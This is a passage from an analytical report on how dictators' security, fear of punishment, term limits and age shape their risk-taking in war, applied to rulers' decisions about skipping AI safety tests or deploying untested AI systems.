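| Monarchy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

In the last column, bosses differ from democracies by a wide margin, while strongmen and juntas no longer differ significantly. This counts against Lai and Slater's theory, which places civilian personalists among the peaceful dictators. It also fits poorly with Weeks's theory, since she expected strongmen to be at least as aggressive as bosses, and since machines in this column start more disputes than democracies do.

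Part of the disagreement over machines probably comes from how regimes are classified. Kim counts as machines some regimes that Geddes and her colleagues code as a mixture of party and personal rule, and in such regimes the party may be unable to restrain the leader. Weeks's index is meant to separate out those leaders, but by Kim's count her classification leaves about 30 percent of autocratic years in a residual category.

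Territory explains less than Kim's argument suggests. When he controlled only for territorial rivalries in the simplest model, the odds for juntas fell from 1.8 to 1.7 times those of democracies, and the odds for strongmen did not fall at all. The gap between juntas and machines lost statistical significance, but partly because the figure for machines rose. The larger drop came when he controlled for every kind of rivalry, but one of his two measures counts a pair of states as rivals if they have had at least three militarized disputes over the same issues. A strongman who keeps picking fights with a neighbor therefore creates a rivalry, and his next fight is then attributed to the rivalry. Kim acknowledges that he treats territorial rivalries as given, although rulers may start them on purpose.

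His better evidence for the territorial explanation comes from dividing disputes by subject. Juntas started more disputes over territory than machines did, but no more disputes over anything else. If officers had a general taste for force, they should have started more of both. Bosses stood out only in disputes that were not about territory. Countries often have the same border quarrels whoever rules them, while a leader may have more choice about whether to start other kinds of dispute. That would fit the view that an unchecked leader's own wishes matter most when he is under the least pressure from circumstances.

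The result for bosses also holds under other methods. Kim's main findings did not change when he counted only disputes in which a state used force, or when he used a separate list of international crises that leaves out accidental clashes. When he compared individual countries instead of pairs, bosses started roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times as many disputes as democracies, while strongmen, juntas and machines did not differ detectably from democracies. His fixed-effects estimates are similar to those in the last column of the table, so his figure for bosses is far above the 1.4 that Weeks obtained by the same method. The two scholars classify rulers differently, and there may be so few civilian personalists that a handful who start many disputes strongly affect the estimates. It is fairly safe to conclude that civilian rulers without an elite audience start more disputes, though how many more is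 uncertain. The evidence is much weaker for military rulers without such an audience.

Kim finds that monarchies are the most peaceful type of all, which is hard to explain if one-man rule simply leads to aggression. He suggests that royal families and consultative councils may restrain kings, or that a shared political culture holds the elite together. Selection could explain the finding equally well, because a king who inherits his throne has not had to fight for it. Deposed monarchs tend to fare badly, so the peacefulness of monarchies would be surprising if fear of punishment after losing office were the main cause of war.

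### From disputes to AI

Insiders who survive a disaster can punish the ruler for it only if they know he took the risk. They will almost certainly know if he orders an invasion, but if he lets a company skip its safety tests, his politburo might not find out even after something goes wrong.

Insiders can also refuse beforehand, a check that doesn't depend on anyone surviving a disaster, but they must know about the decision and think it dangerous. Party officials can learn the consequences of defeat from many past wars, but no government has lived through a loss of control over an advanced AI system. Their skepticism about war might not extend to a technology that could bring growth and better surveillance. If they view AI the way military officers view force, a regime that behaved like a machine in its foreign policy could behave more like a junta in its AI policy.

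Most of the disputes in these data are also small and easy to reverse. A ruler who moves troops to a border can usually withdraw them when the neighbor responds, and he may do this many times in his career. His willingness to start such disputes is weak evidence that he would take a single step he could never undo. None of the ratios above, whether 1.4 or 3.2, is an estimate of how much more likely a personalist ruler is to take an AI gamble.

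Selection probably carries over best to decisions about dangerous AI, because a ruler's appetite for risk tends to stay the same from one decision to the next. It also gives us less reason to expect a ruler to avoid lethal disasters because he would die too, since someone who fought his way to sole power has already accepted a serious chance of dying for it.

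## Fear of punishment after losing office

Weeks worries about rulers who have little to fear from failure, while other political scientists worry about a ruler who expects his enemies to overthrow him and then jail or kill him. Such a ruler may "gamble for resurrection," taking a bad bet because it is his only chance of keeping office and because losing the bet would add little to the punishment he already expects.

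### The logic of a long shot

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to foreign wars. In their model, voters know less than the chief executive about how a war is likely to turn out, and they can't directly see how adventurous he is. They therefore judge by results and remove leaders whose wars go badly. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader a reason to prolong a war that is going badly. If he stops, he will probably lose office, while escalating might bring a victory that saves him. If escalation fails, the country bears the further losses.

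Suppose a leader is losing a war. The numbers in this example are invented. If he accepts a poor settlement, he has a 10 percent chance of keeping office and the country's expected loss is 100. If he escalates, his chance rises to 25 percent, but the country's expected loss rises to 300. He values keeping office at 10 and going to prison after losing it at −20, and his sentence would be the same after a settlement as after a total defeat. Settling is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17 to him, and escalating is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 20 = −12.5. He escalates unless he cares enough about the country's extra loss of 200 to give up his own gain of 4.5.

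The result depends on his punishment being the same whether he settles or is totally defeated. If a settlement meant prison but total defeat meant death, which he values at −60, escalating would be worth −42.5 and he would settle. In the terms used earlier for the AI gamble, a larger disaster hardly increases his *L* once he already expects the worst.

### What happens to leaders who fall

How much a leader has to fear after losing office depends largely on how he leaves. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) collected data on 2,130 leaders of 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. A regular exit follows the country's rules or conventions, as when a leader loses an election or retires. An irregular exit breaks them, usually by force, as in a coup, a revolt or an assassination. There were 1,319 regular exits and about 500 irregular ones.

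Of the leaders who left office in a regular way, 8 percent suffered exile, jail or death within a year, compared with 80 percent of those who left in an irregular way. In the second group, 41 percent went into exile, 22 percent went to prison and 18 percent were killed by their enemies. Goemans counted only the first year to exclude punishment for anything a leader did after his fall, but this also excludes trials that took longer to arrange. He attributes the difference to the new ruler's interest in preventing the old one from returning to power.

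These averages are bad news for a personalist ruler. Nobody can remove him by the rules, so unless he dies in office or chooses to retire, he will probably leave office irregularly.

In Goemans's data, defeat in a crisis or a war raised a leader's risk of irregular removal but had no clear effect on the risk of regular removal. Elected leaders can also win a war and then lose the next election, as Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush did. An elected leader therefore gains little from a desperate military gamble, while a ruler who fears a coup may think his life depends on it.

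### Who keeps fighting a losing war

In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) used leaders' fates to explain why some governments refuse to end wars they expect to lose. After a moderate defeat, the leader of a democracy will probably lose office but keep his freedom. A highly repressive dictator can often stay in power by force. Both have reason to lower their war aims and settle before a moderate defeat becomes a disaster.

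The most dangerous regimes in this theory are the intermediate ones, which shut much of the population out of power but aren't repressive enough to hold it down after a failed war. Their leaders expect severe punishment even for a moderate defeat, so they keep fighting and may demand more from the enemy because they need larger gains to satisfy people at home. A personalist ruler who firmly controls his police belongs with the leaders who settle. Saddam Hussein settled in 1991, accepting a ceasefire after losing Kuwait, and then crushed the revolts that followed.

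Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, expressed the incentive as a formula. A leader stays in office if at least half of *n* people support him, and each does so with a probability *s* that rises as the war goes better. His chance of staying is roughly

Φ(√*n* (*s* − ½)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

With *n* = 200 and support of *s* = 0.4, the leader has an 8 percent chance of staying in office. Suppose a risky strategy is equally likely to raise *s* to 0.6 or lower it to 0.2. Average support is still 0.4, but his chance of staying rises to 46 percent, because he is nearly safe at 0.6 and had little to lose at 0.4. If he started at 0.6, a strategy equally likely to move *s* to 0.8 or 0.4 would cut his chance from 92 percent to 54, and he would refuse it. A leader with no taste for risk in itself will therefore still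 gamble when he is likely to lose office.

Unlike Downs and Rocke's voters, the supporters in this model know everything the leader knows. But they can't commit to keeping a leader who gets a bad result, even if that commitment would have stopped him from gambling.

Goemans and Fey suggest that a leader who answers to more people will have more extreme attitudes to risk. The formula is consistent with this, since with only 20 supporters the first bet above raises the leader's chance of staying in office from 33 percent to just 38 percent. That would make dictators less prone to desperate gambles than democratic leaders, but the formula assumes that supporters decide independently. Twenty generals might all turn on a ruler at once if, for instance, a particular city fell, which would give him a strong reason to risk everything to hold it.

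Their historical case is Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917. By the end of 1916, German leaders expected to lose the First World War if it went on. They had refused to reward the working class with political reform and hoped to use annexed land and payments from the enemy instead. They feared that a peace without those gains would bring down the monarchy. British leaders could also win support by extending the vote, which they did in 1918.

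Sinking merchant ships without warning might force Britain to negotiate, but it was likely to bring the United States into the war. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had long resisted such attacks as an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's existence. He asked the admirals where Germany would be if they were wrong, and they asked where he expected it to be by autumn without the submarines. On January 8, 1917, Field Marshal Hindenburg noted that the high command expected war with America. The emperor and his advisers approved the campaign the next day. President Wilson asked Congress to declare war on April 2, and in November 1918 the emperor fled to the Netherlands.

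The German case is good evidence that leaders will knowingly risk turning a defeat into a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that they did so out of fear for themselves, because they also feared for Germany, and some of the testimony comes from memoirs they wrote after losing. Goemans and Fey chose the case for its importance and accept that it can't replace a test on many wars.

The case also shows that insiders do not always restrain a ruler. The emperor did not decide alone, and the chancellor argued against the campaign for months. But the generals and the conservative elite pushed for the gamble because they expected to fall along with the monarchy.

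### Who starts a conflict

The same fear can lead a ruler to start a war. In *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans (2011) argue that leaders who expect to be removed by force have much to gain from conflict and little to lose, while the reverse is true of leaders who expect a regular exit. They tested this on more than eighty years of international conflict and on the history of Central American leaders from 1848 to 1918.

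Besides the chance of victory, a war gives a ruler an excuse to send dangerous officers to the front. In 1978, while purging his inner circle, Idi Amin of Uganda put down a revolt by two of his best regiments and sent troops into Tanzania after the survivors. When Tanzanian forces retook the area, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where no battle had taken place, and concluded that Amin's men had executed them as mutineers. Amin lost the war and fled into exile in 1979. If he had not invaded, another mutiny might have led to much the same fate or a worse one.

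In Goemans's data, leaders who started conflicts had a lower risk of losing office, especially by irregular means, and winning made surprisingly little difference. This fits a war like Amin's, which sent his rivals to the front, better than a gamble on victory. The pattern may not carry over to AI, since deploying a dangerous system doesn't send rivals away to fight. The lower risk may also partly reflect who starts conflicts, because leaders who feel safe at home are freer to start them.

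Chiozza and Goemans had earlier found that leaders became less likely to start a crisis as their risk of losing office rose, which seemed to contradict the theory. But they grouped together all the ways of losing office. If leaders facing electoral defeat become more cautious while those facing a coup become more aggressive, an average over both groups can hide the aggression of the second, which is much smaller.

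Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, applied the argument to bargaining before a war. A leader makes concessions more readily if the outcome has little effect on his hold on office and if losing office would not bring harsh punishment. Suppose that giving up a province raises one leader's chance of removal by 5 percentage points and another's by 20, and that removal would be a loss of 10 units for the first and 30 for the second. The expected loss from the concession is 0.5 units for the first leader and 6 for the second, so the second may fight over land that the first would give up. Debs and Goemans report that their model correctly predicts which kinds of non-democracy get into wars. The model also offers an explanation of why democracies seldom fight one another, since an elected leader can usually compromise without much personal risk.

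### Secure and insecure rulers

These findings appear to conflict with Weeks's account, in which unchecked rulers take risks because they are less likely to lose office after a defeat. If personalist rulers usually stay in office after a defeat, they should have little need for the desperate bets that Goemans and his coauthors describe.

Both accounts can be right if they describe different rulers, or the same ruler in different years. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each ruler considers a gamble with a 40 percent chance of success. He gains 5 in prestige if it succeeds and loses 30 if he is removed, 10 from losing office and 20 from going to prison.

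| Chance of keeping office | Secure personalist | Leader whose party can remove him | Personalist facing a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| If he holds back | 95% | 80% | 10% |
| If the gamble succeeds | 98% | 95% | 60% |
| If the gamble fails | 92% | 30% | 2% |
| Overall, if he gambles | 94% | 56% | 25% |
| Net value of gambling to him | +1.8 | −5.2 | +6.6 |

The secure ruler gambles because he loses little if the gamble fails, while the ruler facing a coup expects to lose office anyway. The party leader holds back because failure would ruin his good position. Even if his colleagues would let him retire in peace, so that he lost only 10 by being removed, he would still hold back by a small margin.

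The remedies differ too. Harsher punishment has almost no effect on the secure ruler, because he doesn't expect to suffer it. If the loss from removal were 100 instead of 30, the gamble would still be worth 1.4 to him. Its value to the ruler facing a coup would rise from 6.6 to 17.2, so harsher punishment makes him more reckless. The secure ruler would become more careful if insiders gained the power to remove him, the remedy implied by Weeks's account.

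Researchers can't easily separate the effects of a ruler's fear of a coup from those of his control over appointments, because the fear leaves fewer traces. Leopoldo Galtieri's invasion of the Falklands, for example, looks like the act of a junta whose officers favored force, but Goemans lists it among wars that leaders started to head off a coup. A better test would compare personalist rulers by how much danger they face, using signs such as recent plots and mutinies, to see whether the safest and the most threatened both start more conflicts than those in between.

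### Desperate gambles with AI

Goemans and Fey list introducing a new weapon as one way a leader can add risk to a war. An untested AI system could serve the same purpose. A ruler who is losing might let it choose targets, attack the enemy's networks or direct forces faster than his officers can check its decisions.

A ruler who is losing a war is in the position most like Germany's in 1917. He has a deadline, he may expect to fall if he settles, and military success could save him. He has little time to develop a new system, so he would probably take an existing one and remove its tests and human checks. Whether this risks a local or a global disaster depends on how capable the system is, and most countries that are losing wars don't have the best AI.

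A ruler who is falling behind a rival in AI is usually less desperate, because leaders seldom lose office just for coming second in a technology. He has time to copy, buy or negotiate. He becomes desperate if he believes the rival will use its lead to overthrow him, and he may be wrong about that. I worry less about his desperation than about the first ruler's, but more about what he could build, since a country close behind the leading one can afford a very capable system.

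A ruler facing a revolt has the least time of all, so he can use only the AI systems he already has. He would want them for surveillance and policing, and perhaps for weapons that work without soldiers who might refuse to fire. Most of these uses endanger his own people more than the rest of the world. The danger extends beyond his country if he gives a capable system wide control over the army or the communications network because he no longer trusts the people who run them.

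All three rulers still have something to lose in a disaster that would kill everyone. In Goemans's data, only 18 percent of the leaders who left by irregular means died within the year, so most violent removals are survivable. At that death rate, the leader described earlier, who can raise his chance of keeping office from 10 to 25 percent, would lower his chance of being killed after a fall from about 16 percent to 13.5 percent. If the AI system has more than roughly a 3 percent chance of killing everyone, using it makes him more likely to die. He might accept that risk to stay in power, and a ruler responsible for many deaths would expect worse odds of surviving a fall than the average. But most desperate rulers would have far more to lose from a lethal AI disaster than from a lost war, provided they believe it could happen.

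### Amnesty, exile and safe retirement

If fear of punishment drives these gambles, a safe way out of office should reduce them, though how much depends on the terms. In the first illustration, an unconditional promise that the leader will never go to prison cuts his gain from escalating from 4.5 to 1.5. He still escalates, because he still wants to keep office. If the promise holds only when he settles, settling is worth 1 to him and escalating is still worth −12.5, so he settles. An amnesty offered to a ruler with a dangerous AI system would therefore work best if it ended once he deployed the system.

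A ruler who is offered safety in return for leaving office also has to believe the offer. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003. Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. When the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Muammar Gaddafi in June 2011, during Libya's civil war, some commentators argued that it gave him a reason to stay and fight. He stayed, and rebels killed him that October. An amnesty at home is probably harder to believe than an offer of exile, since a new government has reasons to keep the old ruler from returning to power.

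The peace terms that foreign rivals demand also affect a leader's calculation. In December 1916 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, called for full reparation and blamed the war on Prussia's "military caste", which Britain wanted removed. Goemans and Fey say that this amounted to asking Germany's leaders to sign their own death warrant. British ministers knew that Germany might respond with unrestricted submarine warfare, and preferred that risk to the concessions a settlement would require. A state that leads in AI would face a similar choice when deciding whether to demand the fall of a rival government that had a dangerous AI system ready to use.

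But a secure ruler who is offered a safe, comfortable exile has even less to fear from failure, and may take risks he would otherwise have refused. Limiting the offer to rulers who give up the system before any harm occurs would reduce this problem, though a ruler could still build a dangerous system to be rewarded for giving it up.

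## How long a ruler expects to rule, and term limits

A ruler who will be out of power before a disaster arrives has less reason to prevent it. Fear of a coup can make a ruler desperate, but even one who expects a safe retirement may leave a distant danger to his successor. Economists have mostly studied this problem in taxation and property, where a ruler can also gain now by harming the country later.

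### The ruler as owner

Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, contrasts a roving bandit, who takes everything because he will soon move on, with a "stationary bandit", who takes a share every year and so gains if his victims stay alive, work and invest. He also gains by providing order and other public goods, because they raise the income he taxes. Olson's example is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but suppressed roving bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to those bandits. Reading about Feng led Olson to see some truth in a remark by a monarchist in a poor Italian village, who said that a king owns his country and so fixes what is broken, as a house owner fixes bad wiring.

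How much an autocrat spends on public goods depends on his share of any increase in national income. If he collects a third, he will spend until his last dollar adds only three dollars to national income. By the same reasoning, he would pay for a safety measure only if it prevented expected losses of at least three times its cost. A ruling majority that collected the same taxes and also earned a third of national income in the market would pay if the measure prevented expected losses of at least one and a half times its cost. Democracies do worse when narrow interests set policy. Olson calculates that a lobby representing 1 percent of a country's earning capacity can profit from a favor until it costs society a hundred times what the lobby gains.

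This reasoning assumes that the autocrat expects to stay in power. Suppose a factory is worth 100 and pays 8 a year in tax (invented numbers, ignoring interest). A ruler who expects to stay 20 more years would collect 160 in tax, but one who expects to stay only one year would collect 8, so he gains more by seizing the factory. He also has reason to repudiate his debts and print money. Olson concludes that such a ruler has become a roving bandit again. A ruler faces a similar choice about skipping safety tests on an AI system if the advantage comes immediately and the harm comes years later.

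In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats the secure ruler as something like a profit-maximizer, and names Stalin and Mao as rulers who were not. Mao held power until he died, yet the famine that followed his Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people he could have taxed. Olson himself writes that most of the harm autocrats do to society comes from their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains. A lead in AI offers all of these, so expecting a long rule may increase the value a ruler sees in that lead as much as it increases his caution.

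### Evidence from property and foreign aid

Clague, Keefer and colleagues, including Olson, tested the argument in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996). They could not observe how long autocrats expected to last, so they used how long each had already ruled. An autocrat who has survived his early years can reasonably expect to stay in power longer, because coup attempts become less likely. In their data for 1948 to 1982, the chance of an attempt was 32 percent in an autocrat's first year, 20 percent in his second and below 10 percent in most years after his sixth.

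Clague and colleagues compared years in power with six signs of secure property, including inflation, bankers' credit ratings and the share of money that people kept in banks. Longer rule was associated with better protection on all six, and the association was statistically significant on three. Good policy might also keep a ruler in office, which would produce the same pattern. They argue that the more likely bias runs against their theory, because some insecure autocrats survive by plundering the economy to pay soldiers and allies. *Political Instability and Growth in Dictatorships* (Overland, Simons and Spagat, 2000) models a ruler whose policies affect his chance of losing power, so a short horizon is partly his own doing. In the model, a dictator plunders the economy if the country starts with little capital and lets it grow if the country starts with enough.

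Foreign aid provides another test, since a dictator can invest it or keep it. Wright (2008), in *To Invest or Insure?*, studied dictatorships in 71 developing countries from 1961 to 2001. Aid was associated with economic growth where dictators had long time horizons and with economic contraction where they had short ones. Kilby and Kline (2012), in a comment also titled *To Invest or Insure?*, reran the analysis and found that the positive result depended on two observations for Jordan. Without them, aid had no effect under dictators with long horizons but still did harm under dictators with short horizons. The evidence that insecurity makes rulers careless is therefore stronger than the evidence that security makes them careful.

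The ruling group in an institutionalized autocracy can also expect to stay in power longer than its leader. Under Mexico's long-ruling party, the PRI, each president served a single six-year term, but the party expected to govern for decades, so it had reason to stop a president from ruining the country. Clague and colleagues therefore also counted how long each ruling group had held power, and found much the same association with secure property. A personalist ruler's colleagues have less to protect after he is gone, since his regime often falls with him.

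Olson concedes that democratic leaders may have even shorter horizons than autocrats, but argues that property is still safest in old democracies because courts protect it whoever is in office. New democracies lack this advantage because courts and precedents take time to build. Among countries that changed regime, Clague and colleagues found that autocratic years were better than democratic ones on three of the six measures and no different on the rest. Even the oldest democracies have few precedents for advanced AI, so their leaders' own horizons matter more for AI than for property.

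Some dictatorships also have useful institutions of this kind. *Do authoritarian institutions constrain?* (2008) covers 121 authoritarian regimes between 1950 and 2002. Legislatures that could bind the ruler were associated with higher growth and investment, and non-binding legislatures with slower growth.

### Whether the harm arrives in time

A simple formula shows how much the horizon could matter. If a ruler has the same chance *h* of losing office every year, a harm *T* years away falls within his tenure with probability

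(1 − *h*)^*T*.

The table is an illustration that compares a secure ruler, an insecure one, and a leader who is sure to serve four more years and then leave.

| Years until the harm | Secure ruler (*h* = 0.05) | Insecure ruler (*h* = 0.25) | Leader who leaves after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.003 | 0 |

The secure ruler is more than ten times as likely as the insecure one to still be in office when a harm arrives in ten years, but only 1.6 times as likely if it arrives in two. In the report's first example, racing ahead brought a ruler a gain of 2 and an expected loss of 5. Suppose he gets the gain immediately and ignores any harm after he leaves office. If the disaster is ten years away, his expected loss falls to 3 if he is secure and 0.28 if he is insecure, so only the insecure ruler races. If it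 is two years away, the losses are 4.5 and 2.8, and both rulers wait.

The difference would disappear if the gain were as distant as the harm, because the ruler would be equally likely to have left office before either arrived. It also shrinks if the disaster would kill everyone, since a retired president would die too. How long a ruler expects to rule matters most for disasters that would leave a former ruler unharmed.

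Forecasts of AI progress give a rough idea of *T*. An important milestone is AI that can do AI research without people, because each generation might then build the next faster than anyone could check it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that this may be only one or two years away. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 academic researchers about a more demanding milestone, when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance of reaching it by 2047. The survey is now old for such a fast-moving field, and Amodei's company sells the technology he is forecasting.

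If Amodei is right and trouble follows quickly, most of today's rulers will probably still be in office, and differences in how long they expect to rule should affect their choices only a little. An American president whose last term ends in January 2029 would be in office for a disaster in 2028, but not for one in 2030. If the danger is twenty years away, only a very secure ruler has much reason to expect to be in office when it comes. But rulers act on the date they believe, so one who trusts the later forecast may neglect a danger that is close.

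### What a term limit changes

A leader in his last permitted term no longer has to please voters. Besley and Case (1995) compared American governors from 1950 to 1986 who could run again with those who could not. Taxes and spending changed when a term limit applied, but only under Democratic governors. Ferraz and Finan (2011) found that Brazilian mayors who could seek re-election stole 27 percent less than mayors who could not.

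Last-term leaders have also won at least one more election than first-term leaders, so they may simply be more skilled politicians. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) separated the effect of skill from the effect of being able to run again by using differences in term limits between American states and over time. Among governors with equal time in office, those who could run again delivered faster growth and lower taxes. Re-elected governors also did better than first-term governors under the same rules. Term limits therefore weaken the incentive to perform and remove some experienced leaders.

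The evidence on war is more relevant to AI risk. Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2014) examined conflicts between states from 1816 to 2001 and found that pairs of democracies were generally less likely to fight than other pairs, except when their leaders faced binding term limits. If the prospect of re-election restrains leaders from fighting, a president in his last term may also be freer to take risks with dangerous AI.

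A term limit also reduces what a leader can gain from racing. Suppose an AI lead is worth 1 to him for each year he remains in office, and racing gives him a 20 percent chance of getting it. His expected gain is 2 with ten years left, but only 0.4 with two years left. If racing also carries a 5 percent chance of a disaster that he would count as a loss of 30, his expected loss is 1.5, so he races in the first case and waits in the second. This assumes the disaster would come before he leaves office. If it would come later and he expects no blame, he has reason to race even with two years left.

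Finally, a term limit gives a leader a regular way out of office, which was far safer than an irregular one in Goemans's data. Clague and colleagues add that a ruling party can credibly promise a deposed leader a safe and comfortable retirement. A leader who trusts that promise has little need to take large risks to stay in power.

I think the safe exit is the most valuable of these effects in an autocracy, where the ruler faces little threat of losing an election even without a term limit. In a democracy whose leaders already retire safely, a term limit adds less protection and weakens accountability more.

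### When rulers remove the limit

China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 in March 2018 to end the two-term limit on the presidency. The more powerful post of party leader had no formal limit, but Xi Jinping's predecessor, Hu Jintao, had given up both posts after ten years. Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022. Russia's 2020 constitutional changes kept a two-term limit but stopped counting Vladimir Putin's earlier terms, which allows him to stay until 2036. A Russian law later that year gave former presidents lifetime immunity from prosecution, but Putin ran again in 2024.

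Olson's argument implies that both men should have become more careful, since they could expect to live with the results of their policies for longer. Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, less than two years after the change. The invasion counts against the idea that a long horizon is enough to make a ruler cautious. But one invasion can't show that removing the limit made him reckless, and Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014, while the old limit applied.

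Trying to remove a term limit can also shorten a ruler's time in office. Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso tried to lift his limit in October 2014, after 27 years in power. Protesters set fire to the parliament, and he fled the country. Alpha Condé of Guinea won a third term under a new constitution in 2020, and soldiers overthrew him the next year. A ruler who removes the limit gives up a scheduled exit for a longer stay that he may not get. If he misjudges his security, he moves from the first column of the table to the second and can no longer count on a quiet retirement.

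Rulers who abolish term limits usually dominate their governments already, so researchers can't attribute everything these rulers do afterward to the abolition. In China, for instance, the vote on term limits was lopsided partly because Xi already controlled the party.

### Whether voters reward prevention

Letting a leader run again makes him more careful about a disaster only if voters care about preventing it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, but on average they did not respond to spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and firefighter training.

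Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of damage in total, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. Much of the benefit arrives while the president is still in office, so his short horizon can't fully explain why preparedness is neglected. They suggest that voters may prefer payments they receive personally or discount the future heavily. Voters also rarely see preparedness work in the news and can't observe the damage that would have happened without it.

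Voters may value prevention but doubt that it works. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in a part of Malawi that floods almost every year to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates with different disaster policies. They favored candidates who had worked on relief over those who had worked on preparedness. When he told them whether the policies had succeeded, they valued effective preparedness about as much as effective relief. They also became more willing to reward preparedness after seeing it succeed in several rounds. The choices were hypothetical, but respondents knew the problem well. In *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative argues that legislators in the United States underestimate public support for preparedness.

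That is modestly encouraging for AI safety, but voters can't learn whether a safety test works the way they learn from yearly floods. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, makes a related point in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). If a government improves its oversight of AI, success may mean that nothing dramatic happens, which is hard to show to voters. The government could win credit for relief after a blackout, but not after an extinction, because no voters would be left.

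Randall Stone (2009), in *Risk in International Politics*, argues that democracies would buy too little protection even if voters were well informed and patient. A few people are usually much more exposed to a risk than the rest. Stone writes a person's loss as *e*^α, where α is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². The median voter then loses *e*^μ, while the average loss is *e*^(μ + σ²/2), which is about 1.65 times the median when σ = 1 and 7.4 times when σ = 2. The median voter decides how much protection to buy, and wants less than the average loss would justify.

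Rules that require more than a simple majority make this worse, because the deciding vote then belongs to someone even less exposed. They do the most damage when a risk is new, since spending on it starts at zero and stays there if nobody can get enough votes to raise it. Stone's account fits an AI failure that disrupts one region or industry well, but not a loss of control that kills everyone, because everyone would be equally exposed. His argument still works, though, when people only disagree about how exposed they are, as he thinks Americans and Europeans did over climate change. If a minority of voters fear extinction from AI and the median voter doesn't, the government will spend what the median voter wants.

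Stone's remedy is to delegate such decisions to specialists who worry about the risk more than the median voter does. A personalist ruler can also appoint such specialists, and he doesn't need a majority to fund them. But he can overrule them when their advice becomes inconvenient, and no court can hold him to a promise not to.

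## Old age, succession and the wish for a legacy

Even a ruler who has abolished his term limit and controls his army has a shorter time horizon in old age. By the reasoning above, this should make him careless about harms more than a few years away. Old age also leaves him less time to achieve whatever he wants to be remembered for. Most research on older leaders concerns war, and the findings of the main studies conflict.

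### Whether older leaders fight more

Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005), in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, compared leaders' ages with military disputes in more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. Older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate disputes. The increase was largest in regimes between democracy and dictatorship. In personalist regimes, however, the risk of conflict fell with the leader's age, relative to other regimes.

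Selection could explain that exception. Suppose half of the personalist rulers who take power at 45 are reckless (the numbers are invented). If 30 percent of the reckless ones and 60 percent of the cautious ones are still in power at 70, two-thirds of the remaining rulers will be cautious, though no individual has changed. The finding is therefore weak evidence that any particular ruler becomes more cautious with age.

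The general finding has a similar weakness, since voters may prefer an older, more experienced candidate when they expect a war. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, avoided this problem by studying very close national elections between candidates of very different ages. Chance largely decides who wins such elections, so countries that narrowly chose the older candidate should otherwise resemble those that narrowly chose the younger one. The countries that chose the older candidate were much less likely to engage in military conflict.

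This is better evidence about democracies than the older study, and it supports the opposite conclusion. The estimated effect was larger when a president's party also controlled the legislature and in well-established democracies. Bertoli and colleagues suggest that a leader's own traits matter more when he has more influence over foreign policy or is more secure in office. If that holds outside democracies, age should matter most under personalist rule, and it should make rulers more cautious.

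A study of close elections compares, say, a new leader of 70 with a new leader of 45, so it can't show how a leader changes between his first year in power and his fifteenth. Bertoli and colleagues link their result to the decline in aggression with age found in research on crime and personal quarrels. But aggression has little to do with an order to skip safety tests, which a ruler could give calmly, out of impatience.

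### Little time to lose and little time to win

Suppose a ruler can get a lead in AI in three years by racing or in ten years by working carefully. Racing carries a 5 percent chance of a disaster in the third year, which he would count as a loss of 100 if he were alive to see it. He values the lead only if he is alive when it comes. A ruler of 45 has a 99 percent chance of living three more years and a 95 percent chance of living ten. For a ruler of 74, the chances are 88 and 60 percent. (The survival odds are roughly those of American men, and the other numbers are invented.)

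The younger ruler races only if he values the lead at more than about 124, while the older one needs to value it at only more than about 16. Nearly all of this difference comes from what each man gives up by waiting, because both would probably live through the first three years. The older man would also lose fewer years of life in a fatal disaster, which makes racing even more attractive to him.

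The result changes if the older ruler expects full credit for a success that comes after his death. He then gains nothing by hurrying, so he waits, however much he values the lead. He can expect such credit only if his successor continues his work and honors his name. Xi Jinping has called the Soviet Union's choice of Mikhail Gorbachev a fatal mistake, according to The New York Times' *In China, a forbidden question looms, who leads after Xi?*. Mao, who had watched Khrushchev denounce Stalin three years after Stalin's death, launched the Cultural Revolution at 72. His supporters called his heir apparent, Liu Shaoqi, "China's Khrushchev". Mao also wanted to recover power he had lost, so fear for his legacy was only one of his reasons.

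A wish for fame makes a ruler hurry toward a triumph, but it should also make him more afraid of human extinction, provided he believes the danger is real. If an AI system killed everyone, a selfish ruler of 74 would lose perhaps a dozen years of life, while one who lived for his place in history would also lose all of that, because nobody would be left to remember him.

### The succession dilemma

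If a trusted heir makes an old ruler more patient, he has a reason to name one early. Few dictators do, because naming an heir is dangerous, though refusing to name one is also dangerous.

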